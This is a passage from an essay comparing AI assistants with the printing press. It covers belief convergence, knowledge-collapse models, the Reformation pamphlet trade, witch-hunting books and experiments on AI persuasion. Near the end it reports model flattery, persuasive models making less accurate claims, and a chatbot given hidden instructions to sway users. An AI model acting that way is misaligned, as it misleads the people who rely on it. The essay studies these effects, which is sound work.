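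Judgments about ideas may be changing too. An outside analysis estimated that AI had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance and scored papers one point higher on average. If such reviews influence which papers a conference accepts, they could affect researchers who never use an assistant.

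### Whether beliefs are converging

Chatbots can change people's opinions in experiments, but that makes people more alike only if the opinions move in the same direction. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could happen because models learn opinions from people and repeat them to other people, whose opinions then go into the next model. A belief that becomes dominant this way could stay dominant even if it were false.

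Their mathematical version has n people and one assistant, all trying to estimate the same number. Each person makes measurements, tells the assistant what they now think, and hears its combined estimate. They treat the assistant as an independent witness, although their own opinion is already part of its answer, so they count their own evidence twice. They become more confident, the assistant learns from their greater confidence, and the cycle repeats. Let λ₁ be the weight the assistant gives to each person's opinion, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the assistant's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own opinion. The group settles on a wrong value if

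n λ₁ λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the product above 1. New measurements keep arriving, but the double-counted opinions grow faster and outweigh them. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right value.

The condition for lock-in looks very easy to meet with a billion users, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people (and presumably models) give less weight to each opinion as a group grows. Fact-checking, and knowledge that models gain from sources other than users, would also weaken the feedback loop between users and models. The theoretical model shows that lock-in is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

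They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted another copy that could see everyone's views. On all four topics, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. Because one model played every part, the result may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

The real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had over a year on a website offering free access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on those to do with morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. The team then looked for sudden changes in the trend on days when the site switched to a newer version, since most other influences change gradually. The trend turned downwards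 at all three switches they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six of their measures also fell after switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring a convergence of beliefs over time, but it tracks what people typed into a chatbot rather than what they believe. Users may have narrowed their questions because a new version was especially good at certain tasks, or because one subject dominated the news. A direct test would ask the same people the same questions for several years and compare those who use assistants with those who don't. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want randomized experiments, which they think AI companies are best placed to run.

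### What pushes people together and what pulls them apart

One cause of convergence is that an assistant usually gives one answer, while a search engine gives a page of links. Users can ask for alternatives, but Agarwal and colleagues' experiment suggests that many accept what appears first.

Training on human ratings makes a model's answers more uniform. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% prefer another. A model that always gives the first answer pleases 60% of them. A model that gives each answer as often as people prefer it pleases only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Training for approval therefore rewards the model for dropping the minority's answer. Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in the programs that developers use to predict human ratings. When 25 people judged each of many answers, the programs were less accurate where the judges disagreed.

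A few companies also supply most AI answers, and their models share training text and many mistakes. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues compare a single global AI system, which pools people's beliefs, to several local systems, each trained on nearby or specialized data. In their mathematical model, replacing the local systems with the global one always makes learning worse on at least one subject.

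Personalization works against convergence, at least between people. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes an email tool that learns how its user likes to write. Qiu and colleagues doubt that personalization prevents lock-in, because it may only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. By their formula, though, a chamber with one person locks in only if λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1, so either the person or the assistant must trust the other more than itself. This is much stricter than the condition for 100 people, although a personalized assistant would presumably give its user's opinion a lot of weight.

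Rival companies could also train models with different politics. If people chose the assistant that agreed with them, they would become more like their political allies and less like their opponents, and the average similarity across everyone might not change. Eisenstein thought print had a similarly mixed effect, with devout households reading more narrowly and scholars more widely.

Users can get more varied answers by changing how they ask. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images who avoids clichés. Among answers that expressed a clear idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the prompt spread answers more evenly across ideas without clearly adding new ones. Qiu and colleagues suspect that variety rose in some of their data because users had learned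 to do more with the models. A person who uses an assistant to find unfamiliar books can also read more widely, even if others find the same books.

Two experiments treat homogenization as depending on how people and models divide the work. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares writers with no AI, one general assistant or two specialized ones, on the theory that a single assistant pulls everyone towards the same ideas. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) has AI run most of the process and varies the stage at which a person steps in.

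### How knowledge could collapse

People could become more alike without knowing less. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) worry instead that assistants could make people stop adding to the knowledge they share. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Good decisions need both, and in their model knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.

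A doctor who studies a difficult case learns about the patient, which helps the doctor directly, and a little about the disease, which mostly helps other doctors. If an AI gives good advice about the patient, the doctor has much less reason to study the case, and the knowledge about the disease that would have come from studying it is lost too.

The model represents general knowledge as a shared estimate of something that keeps changing. The stock of knowledge, X, is the precision of that estimate (1 divided by its variance). In each period, people's learning adds an amount L, and changes in the world make some of the old knowledge out of date. If s measures how much the world changes, next period's stock is given by

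1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + L) + s

When s = 0.1 and the stock is 5, learning that adds 5 makes the right-hand side 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 0.2, which is 1/5, so the stock stays at 5. If nobody learns anything, the stock falls to 3.3, then 2.5, then 2.

How much people learn depends on the reward, which is proportional to G(X), the chance that the shared estimate is close enough to be useful. That chance is 97% when the stock X is 5 and 68% when it is 1. The reward also falls as AI advice gets better. The most important quantity is the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward falls by 1%.

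Collapse can sustain itself only if the elasticity is above 4. Suppose the stock X is already small and then halves. The chance G falls to about 71% of its previous value, because for small stocks it is proportional to the square root of X. The smaller stock also needs less upkeep, so learning has to be only a quarter of its previous level to maintain it. With an elasticity of 2, learning falls to half its previous level, which is still enough for the stock to recover. With an elasticity of 6, learning falls to an eighth, and the stock shrinks further.

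Even when the elasticity is above 4, a society that starts with plenty of knowledge can keep it as long as the AI is not too accurate. Past a certain accuracy, collapse follows wherever the society starts. The paper proves this without putting numbers on it, but an invented example shows how abrupt the change can be. Let learning be

L = c (r G(X))^ε

where ε is the elasticity and r is the reward that remains once AI is available, with r = 1 before AI. The constant c is set so that the stock stays at 5 without AI. The example leaves out the diminishing returns to a person's own learning.

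| Cut in the reward for learning | Final stock, elasticity 2 | Final stock, elasticity 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 0 |

With an elasticity of 6, a 24% cut still leaves a stock of about 1.3, but a 25% cut eventually destroys it. The decline takes many periods, so people might not recognize it until long after the AI has passed the threshold.

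Better AI therefore helps people up to a point and harms them beyond it. One remedy Acemoglu and colleagues consider is to find better ways to pool what people learn, which always helps in their model. The other is to make AI advice deliberately less precise. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents while knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

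Other models support similar warnings through different mechanisms. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Baumann and colleagues model people who choose between making an effort and using an AI that becomes less helpful as more people use it. In their model, people can end up worse off than before AI existed.

### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that learning has public benefits which AI could reduce, but they dispute how far the danger extends. Their most important objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity for this purpose. They expect it to vary a lot between occupations, since doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability, while people in other jobs may have little reason to keep learning. Acemoglu and colleagues make much the same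 point about medical training. The table shows that the loss can be modest at an elasticity of 2 and total at 6.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the mathematical proofs that AI systems have since produced strengthen the objection. In an extension of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some knowledge of its own. The stock then no longer falls to zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. In the example above, suppose AI adds 1 each period, a fifth of what people added before. With an elasticity of 6 and a 25% cut in the reward, the stock settles at about 3.3 instead of 0. The outcome depends on how much AI contributes, which already looks like a lot in mathematics.

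The evidence that people are sharing less comes mainly from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, relative to similar sites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. This fits the model, but Kallel and El Louadi note that the same discussions may have moved to private chats and company websites. Earlier answers may also have covered some of the missing questions, in which case little was lost.

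Kallel and El Louadi propose testing the theory by checking whether AI advice eventually gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. This would test their own simplified version of the theory, because Acemoglu and colleagues hold the accuracy of AI fixed. In their model, the advice loses its value because people no longer have the general knowledge to use it.

The model also leaves out older people teaching younger ones. Each period has a new group of identical people, who inherit the shared stock of knowledge but never meet their elders. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that including older people who live alongside the young would change the model's conclusions about when knowledge is stable. Her point is plausible, because a retired engineer can teach without the private reward that drives learning in the model.

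Kallel and El Louadi add that people have feared for human knowledge before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful, and later critics had similar fears about print, but knowledge grew anyway. Kallel and El Louadi admit that this precedent is limited, because writing and print stored and spread people's reasoning, whereas AI can do some of the reasoning for them.

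They are most sceptical about the proposed cap on accuracy, because no company would willingly make its product worse and governments that lead in AI have little reason to agree to a limit that others might ignore. They prefer the other remedy, better pooling of what people learn. They suggest AI could help, for example by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a report that others can read.

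## Whom readers of print believed and who lost authority

Early readers of print often had good reason to doubt what they read. Anyone with enough money for type and paper could publish under any name, so the fact that a claim was in print proved little. Readers asked who had written a book, who had printed it and who was selling it. One of Johns's examples of why those people mattered is a quarrel over a star catalogue.

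John Flamsteed became England's first Astronomer Royal in 1675 and spent decades measuring star positions at Greenwich. He had paid for most of his instruments himself, so he regarded the results as his own and wanted to finish checking them before anyone else used them. Isaac Newton needed the measurements for his theory of the moon's motion and would not wait. In 1712 Newton's ally Edmond Halley published a catalogue based partly on papers Flamsteed had handed over under seal, with changes Flamsteed had not approved.

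The catalogue had Flamsteed's name on the title page and royal funding, but nothing in its columns of figures showed that Flamsteed, who had made the observations, thought it corrupt. He later got hold of 300 of the 400 copies and burned most of their contents, and his own version came out in 1725, six years after his death. An astronomer using a catalogue under Flamsteed's name therefore needed to know who had controlled its printing. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had avoided much of this trouble a century earlier by running his own press and paper mill on the island where he worked.

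### Luther and the pamphlet trade

Few readers knew authors and printers well enough to judge them as Newton's circle could. Most relied on the names on title pages, and Martin Luther's printers learned to use his name to sell his works.

In *Print and the Reformation*, the historian Pettegree describes an industry that badly needed such an author. Early printers had produced too many copies of the same few books, and many went bankrupt. Half of what they published between 1450 and 1520 was biblical texts, sermons, books for worship and devotional works, and the Church was their most reliable customer. Printers especially liked indulgences, which were single sheets, printed on one side, for a client who paid in cash. Several of Germany's leading printers worked on the indulgence campaign of 1515, which provoked Luther's Ninety-Five Theses, and four years later they were printing Luther's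 own works.

In the three years after the Theses, Luther published 65 original works. About half were shorter than eight pages, and many were in German rather than Latin. In the usual format, one sheet folded twice made eight pages, so a printer could produce a pamphlet without tying up much money or type. Printers also didn't need to ship pamphlets far, because a traveller could carry one copy to another town, where a local printer could reset the text and have it on sale within two days. By April 1521, printers had issued 615 editions of Luther's works.

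Wittenberg's five successive printers produced an average of eight books a year between 1502 and 1516. Between 1517 and 1546 the town's average was ninety a year, about three million copies in all, and Luther wrote a third of the titles. He took a close interest in printing and persuaded Melchior Lotter of Leipzig to send his son to Wittenberg with better type. Lotter had printed the first Catholic attack on Luther, but he saw that Luther's books would be profitable.

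The painter Lucas Cranach designed title pages for Luther's pamphlets that buyers could recognize on a crowded stall. A single woodcut frame surrounded an empty space, where the printer put the title, Luther's name and the word "Wittenberg". Printers in other towns soon copied the frames, and some falsely put "Wittenberg" on their own editions. The marks that helped readers decide whom to trust were therefore easy to fake, although an accurate copy with a false address still gave readers Luther's text.

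### Why censors could not keep up

In May 1521 Emperor Charles V banned Luther's books throughout the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of German-speaking Europe. Hundreds of princes, bishops and city councils were responsible for enforcing the ban, and some sympathized with Luther. Even a determined official could seize only the copies in his own town, while printers elsewhere reprinted from copies they already had. Suppose a pamphlet was on sale in ten towns, and the authorities in each had an 80% chance of suppressing it. If they acted independently, the chance that all ten succeeded would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

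Small pamphlets were also easy to hide, and people who could not read heard them read aloud. Pedlars called out the titles to attract buyers, and preachers repeated the arguments in sermons. Catholic writers sometimes spread Luther's ideas by accident. Hieronymus Emser quoted Luther to answer him, and so introduced his arguments to Catholics who might not have met them otherwise.

Some modern accounts exaggerate how quickly this happened. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, the historian Ada Palmer said that a printed pamphlet could by then get from Wittenberg to London in 17 days, and the host wrote in his introduction that the Ninety-Five Theses could do the same. Neither gave a source. The speed is possible, since the cities are nearly 900 kilometres apart and a traveller would have had to cover a little over 50 kilometres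 a day.

The history of the Theses does not support the idea that they reached London so quickly, let alone that anyone printed them there. Luther dated them 31 October 1517 and at first circulated them privately. *Printing and Protestants* (2012), by the economist Jared Rubin, names Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel as the places where printed editions quickly appeared. The earliest firm evidence of the Theses in England comes from four months after Luther wrote them, when Erasmus sent a copy to Thomas More with a letter dated 5 March 1518. Palmer's broader point, that pamphlets travelled much faster than books had, does not depend on the figure.

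### Whether presses made cities Protestant

Luther called printing God's greatest gift for spreading the gospel, and historians have long argued about how much the Reformation owed to it. Febvre and Martin called the idea that the press had produced the Reformation ridiculous. Rubin tested the idea by comparing cities across Central and Western Europe, recording whether each had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600.

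Rubin found that cities with presses were somewhat more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 1600, after adjusting for population, universities, bishops, self-government, trade and distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement. Without these adjustments, cities with presses were less likely to become Protestant than cities without them. Printers had settled in large cities and in those with bishops, where there was more demand for books but also more resistance to Luther.

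He worried that this still left out things nobody had recorded, such as how many people could read before printing arrived. So he looked for what economists call an instrument, here a variable that affected where printers settled but had no effect of its own on religion, and chose a city's distance from Mainz. The first printers were Gutenberg's partners and apprentices, who guarded the secret of casting type, and presses spread outwards from Mainz as these men moved.

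For example, suppose that being near Mainz made a city 10 percentage points more likely to have a press and 5 points more likely to become Protestant. If nearness affected religion only through the press, having a press raised the chance of becoming Protestant by 5/10, or 50 percentage points.

| Year | Effect of an early press after adjustments | Effect using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | Not statistically significant | 52.1 points |
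| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The published version of the article, also called *Printing and Protestants* (2014), puts the effect for 1600 at a minimum of 29 points.

The larger figures depend heavily on the assumption that nearness to Mainz made cities more likely to become Protestant only through the press. In the example, if nearness had also raised that chance by one point in some other way, the estimated effect of the press would be 4/10, or 40 points, instead of 50. Rubin found that distance from Mainz was unrelated to several other factors, including whether a city governed itself or had a bishop, but he could not check everything. A different statistical method gave weaker results, including a negative effect for 1600 that was too uncertain to mean much.

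Rubin thinks the figures in the first column are too low because the Church's demand for printing had drawn presses to the places most loyal to it. Pettegree's account of the industry before 1517 makes this plausible. There is good evidence that early presses helped Protestantism spread, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect was. Cologne stayed Catholic even though it was one of the busiest printing cities in Germany.

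### Competition between printers

Rubin treated a city with one printer the same as a city with ten. In *New Media and Market Structure*, Dittmar and Seabold (2017) studied 191 German-speaking cities to see whether competition between printers also mattered. A city council usually gave its official work to one printer, and most councils opposed Luther at first. A printer who depended on that work had a reason to avoid Luther's books, while a rival without a contract had less to lose by printing them. Many printers had no religious loyalty, and in Erfurt, Johan Knappe printed both Luther's works and the pope's condemnation of him.

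To measure what the presses produced, Dittmar and Seabold trained a program on the wording of titles by 459 authors of known religion, then used it to sort the rest into Protestant and Catholic. The program classified the known authors correctly 86% of the time. Dittmar and Seabold counted the printing firms in each city during the ten years before the Reformation, because Luther's popularity later attracted new firms.

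Cities that had had two or more printing firms were about 34 percentage points more likely than cities with one to publish at least 50 Protestant works by 1554, and 31 points more likely to publish at least 50 Catholic works. Competition was associated with more Protestant but not more Catholic printing only at lower thresholds, such as 10 or 25 works.

A second test used printers' deaths, which mostly came at random times. When a printer died, agreements between firms to limit competition often collapsed and new firms entered the market. Cities had about one extra firm for each printer who died in the decade before the Reformation. By this method, an extra firm made a city 13 to 18 percentage points more likely to pass each threshold for Protestant works, but the effect on Catholic works was larger at the two lower thresholds. Competition seems to have increased religious publishing in general,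 and the evidence that it favoured one side is mixed.

Dittmar and Seabold also found that, before 1517, cities that later passed Protestant church laws had printed much the same kinds of religious books as cities that did not. A gap opened in the 1520s. A city that printed unusually many Protestant works between 1518 and 1521 (one standard deviation above the average) was 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to pass such a law by 1554. Printers may have been responding to readers who already wanted reform, so this is weaker evidence than the study of deaths.

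These figures come from a preliminary draft. In a later summary for the London School of Economics, Dittmar and Seabold kept the main conclusion and added that book prices in a city fell by 25% when another firm entered the market. Cheaper books would have helped both reformers and their opponents.

### A false theory with good credentials

The same trade could make a harmful falsehood respectable. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, published the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Witches"). Most people in Europe already believed in harmful magic, but the authorities had seldom tried hard to punish it. Kramer presented witches as members of a conspiracy with the devil. He urged secular judges to hunt them and explained how to question, torture and convict them.

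Heinrich Kramer had a poor reputation among people who had watched him work. In 1485 the bishop of Brixen stopped his witch trials in Innsbruck and told him to leave. But readers elsewhere saw that his book, the Malleus Maleficarum, included a papal bull against witchcraft and an endorsement from the theologians of Cologne. Printers also credited Jacob Sprenger, a professor there, as co-author. The bull was older than the book and had endorsed only Kramer's work as an inquisitor. Some historians suspect that he forged part of the Cologne endorsement, and Sprenger probably wrote none of the text. Readers who checked who had written and approved the book would therefore have been reassured by largely misleading information.

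Printers issued 28 editions by 1650, mostly in two bursts, before 1520 and from the 1570s. About 90,000 people stood trial for witchcraft in Europe between 1450 and 1750, and courts executed about half of them.

Sociologists tested the connection between printing the *Malleus* and witch trials by recording when each of 553 Central European cities held its first trial between 1400 and 1650. About a quarter held at least one. The chance of a first trial in any given year was always small, but the odds were 30% higher when about three editions of the *Malleus* had been printed in the previous ten years instead of one. The team adjusted for religious wars, weather, trade routes and type of city government.

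Cities near places that had recently tried witches were also more likely to start trials. The team proposes that the book gave officials a theory and a method, and that their neighbours' example then persuaded them to use both.

The evidence that the book itself had an effect is suggestive but not strong. The number of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year, so the result could reflect anything else changing across the region at the time. The team also found that cities near places that printed the *Malleus* were no more likely to hold trials than other cities. Books travel, so this does not rule out an effect, but it was the comparison best able to separate the book's effect from that of the period's general mood.

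Printers may also have reissued the *Malleus* because witch-hunting had already created a market for it. But only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489. There is direct evidence that some judges used the book. Nuremberg's council consulted it as early as 1489, and officials in Trier used it to justify trials in the 1580s.

Opponents of the witch trials could publish too. In 1563 the physician Johann Weyer argued that most supposed witches were ill or deluded, and in 1631 the Jesuit Friedrich Spee anonymously published an attack on the use of torture. Both books found readers, but the trials continued for decades after Spee's book appeared.

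### Who gained and who lost

Reformers gained the most at first. According to Pettegree, Luther was the most published author in the history of print by the end of 1521. But he could not control what others did with his example. Zwingli disagreed with him on important points of doctrine, and in 1525 rebellious peasants cited the gospel to support demands that Luther rejected.

Writing in the language people spoke also became more rewarding. About 83% of the printings of Luther's works in his lifetime were in German, and publishers of other kinds of books also moved from Latin to German. Successful printers grew rich, and some built stone mansions in Wittenberg. Scholars may have gained too. LSE reports that professors' pay at Italian universities rose sharply after printing arrived, especially for those who taught scientific subjects, though other changes in Italy could have contributed.

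The pope, bishops and monasteries lost authority wherever the Reformation succeeded, and much of it went to governments. Cantoni (2018) found that secular rulers took enormous wealth from monasteries that closed. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly went into administration instead of the Church. Luther had argued that every Christian could read and interpret the Bible. But from 1555 each prince in the Holy Roman Empire could generally choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, so ordinary people had little say over which church they belonged to, even if they owned a Bible.

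The Catholic Church also used print to strengthen itself. In 1570 Pope Pius V issued a standard missal, the book of texts for the Mass, and ordered churches to use it unless their own version was at least 200 years old. Bishops in different places had used different versions for centuries, and replacing them all by hand copying would have been very hard. Rome had lost much of northern Europe, but it now had more control over worship in places that remained Catholic. Lutheran churches did something similar with printed catechisms and rules for worship.

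In countries with strong Catholic kings, the name of a Protestant author or printer on a title page could put the seller or owner in mortal danger. Publishers there often left out such details, though they had helped to sell Luther's pamphlets in Germany. Readers had to trust the friend or pedlar who supplied the book, so its authority still depended on people they knew.

### Printing in China

Germany had hundreds of rulers and a powerful Church with many critics, so it is a poor guide to what printing does elsewhere. China is a better test because it had a large book trade and very different institutions. The Ottoman Empire is less informative because hardly anyone there printed books in Arabic script before the eighteenth century.

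Chinese printers were carving whole pages into wooden blocks by the ninth century. The government printed the Confucian classics between 932 and 953, and had also printed the Buddhist scriptures by 983. Men who wanted government posts had to pass examinations on the Confucian texts, and from the early fourteenth century they also had to follow the interpretations of one philosopher, Zhu Xi. Printed copies let far more families prepare for the examinations and learn the official interpretations.

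China's book trade grew quickly in the sixteenth century. Publishers sold novels, almanacs, model examination essays and commentaries, some of which departed from the official interpretation of the Confucian classics. The state's hold on learning loosened somewhat, but the civil service examinations lasted until 1905.

China had a rough counterpart to Luther's pamphlets. In 1509 a former soldier named Luo Qing published religious teachings in everyday language. He taught that people could find salvation within themselves without elaborate rituals. His books went through many editions, and sects formed around them. In 1618 officials in Nanjing ordered the printing blocks destroyed. The sects survived, but no part of China broke away under a ruler who had adopted Luo's teachings, as Saxony and other German states did under rulers who had adopted Luther's. Ming China had one emperor and no independent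 princes who could shelter a religious rebel and take over monasteries.

The comparison is limited because a Chinese publisher could store his blocks and print a few copies whenever he had buyers, so he risked less than a European printer did. China also had no equivalent of the papacy, so its history can't show how cheap books would have affected one. But in both China and Germany, printing let writers reach strangers without the approval of local scholars or priests, which seems to follow from the technology itself. Whether those writers displaced existing authorities depended on who ruled and whom the rulers protected.

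## Why people rely on AI assistants and who controls the answers

Readers of early printed books judged a claim partly by the names on the title page, even though printers could fake them. An AI answer usually comes with a product's name but no author, yet people accept many such answers. Philosophers disagree about whether people should accept them, and experiments have begun to measure how much an assistant can change its users' beliefs.

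### When to believe an authority

Epistemic authority has so far meant the standing that people actually give a source. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski asks when they are right to give it. Her account, from a 2012 book that Baril reviews in *Epistemic Authority*, begins with self-trust. People have to trust their senses and memory because they can't check these faculties without relying on them. Other people have much the same faculties, so consistency requires some trust in other people too. On some subjects, a person can see that someone else is more likely to reach beliefs that will survive careful reflection. Zagzebski argues that it is then reasonable to accept the other person's judgment in place of one's own.

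This goes further than taking advice, because under the condition she calls preemption, the authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons instead of being added to them. A patient who treats a cardiologist as an authority doesn't weigh the diagnosis against an article he read last week. Her account also makes authority content-independent, which means that if the cardiologist had reached the opposite conclusion, the patient would have had the same reason to believe it. So anyone who can change what an authority tells people can change what those people believe.

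The main argument for preemption is the authority's track record. Suppose a user gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, an assistant gets 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and the assistant will be right in about 89% of those cases. A user who always accepts the assistant's answer is right 95% of the time, but overruling it in a random third of the disagreements lowers that to 87%.

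The loss comes from overruling blindly, however, and a user sometimes knows something the assistant doesn't, such as an allergy he forgot to mention. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems are epistemic authorities but wants their answers to count as one strong reason among others. He would have users withhold or revisit their trust in four situations:

- the question falls outside the field in which the system has proved reliable
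- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable source disagrees
- the user has a reason that the system probably did not consider

Otherwise, they should defer. In practice this is close to preemption with exceptions, but the exceptions require users to keep thinking about the question. Lange believes that preemption is riskier with AI than with human experts. An expert may hesitate or give a reason that sounds weak, but an AI system often gives no such sign. Its good record can also lead people to assume it has already considered whatever they know. A doctor who simply adopts a system's diagnosis may also stop using her own medical reasoning without gaining other reasons to replace it.

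More generally, Baril suggests that working out one's own beliefs on moral and religious questions may be an important part of living well, even if someone else is more likely to be right.

### Whether an assistant can be an authority

Zagzebski counts thermometers and satellite navigation as authorities, so on her account an accurate assistant could be one too. Many other philosophers think an authority must know or understand more than the people who rely on it, and that this requires beliefs, which language models probably lack.

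The German philosopher Rico Hauswald noticed that people relate to chatbots much as novices relate to experts, as Mizrahi (2025) explains in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*. He proposes a revised definition, on which deferring to a system means treating its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to justify believing them. The outputs must be reliably connected to the facts, but the system doesn't need to have beliefs.

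Mizrahi rejects this, arguing that language models are "bullshit machines" and that they can't take responsibility for what they produce. The phrase "bullshit machines" draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of "bullshit" for talk produced without concern for whether it is true. The first argument has weakened as developers have trained models on results that a program can check, because that training rewards being right. It still has some force on questions whose answers can't be checked this way.

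*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them, however accurate the machine becomes. That seems too strict for everyday use, since a traveller can reasonably believe a departure board without knowing who is responsible for it. Responsibility matters more when something goes wrong and someone has to explain or correct it.

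Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition is too broad, because it would make tree rings an authority on a tree's age. He also thinks redefining "authority" doesn't help a layperson choose between two AI systems that disagree. He suggests treating an AI as if it were a human witness and asking the questions people ask about experts: what is its record, do other experts agree, and what interests might bias it?

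These are good questions, but ordinary users will struggle to answer them. Agreement between assistants is weak evidence because they share many errors, and few users keep a record of how often an assistant was right. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) proposes another approach. It argues that an AI system cannot be an expert, because expertise requires understanding, but that a person who uses one skillfully can form an expert and authoritative partnership with it. This describes a radiologist using a scanning program better than it describes someone asking a chatbot about a rash.

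The comparison with instruments also has a limit. A thermometer that is accurate one day will probably be accurate the next, but an assistant's owner can tilt its answers on one subject while it remains accurate on thousands of others. Users can't detect the tilt from its good record on those other subjects.

### How much people trust the answers

Trust in an assistant can grow with use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid American voters to use it for weekly tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Over about a month, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale and ended higher than trust in AI generally. The rise was small, and people who agreed to use a new chatbot for weeks may have been more open than most to trusting one.

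Most people who see an AI answer don't open its sources. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults. When Google displayed an AI summary, they clicked on a link inside it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Some of them needed only a quick fact, and a search summary isn't the same as a conversation with an assistant. Still, the figures suggest that people seldom use the links in an AI answer to check it.

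Flattery can also raise trust without making answers more accurate. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In its experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

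Users' approval is poor evidence that an answer is right, so training on it can push a model towards flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to praise users' bad ideas. The company started to withdraw the update within days and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### What the persuasion experiments found

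The largest experiments on AI persuasion tested how well models could change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 people in Britain and had them talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with a set of statements on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers then compared the changes with those in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

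Talking to GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points (41%) more than reading a 200-word message it had written, which implies shifts of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. The message is closer to a printed pamphlet, since neither can respond to a reader's objections. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Models told to give facts and evidence persuaded people more than models told to tell stories or appeal to moral values. They moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point, so fears about arguments tailored to each voter look exaggerated, at least for models of that period.

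The team also checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so how much people changed their minds was a poor guide to whether the claims were true. This doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded people, since a model that makes more claims in nine minutes may also make more mistakes.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversation.

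In all these studies, researchers asked people to discuss a chosen subject. Velez and colleagues instead studied people using an assistant for their own purposes. After the first month, they divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

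The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's opinions were spread. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 moves someone in the middle past about 14% of the others, and a shift of 0.034 moves that person past about 1%.

| What people experienced | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion about basic income | 0.034 |
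| A paid task discussing social media with a chatbot that favoured it | 0.168 |
| One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

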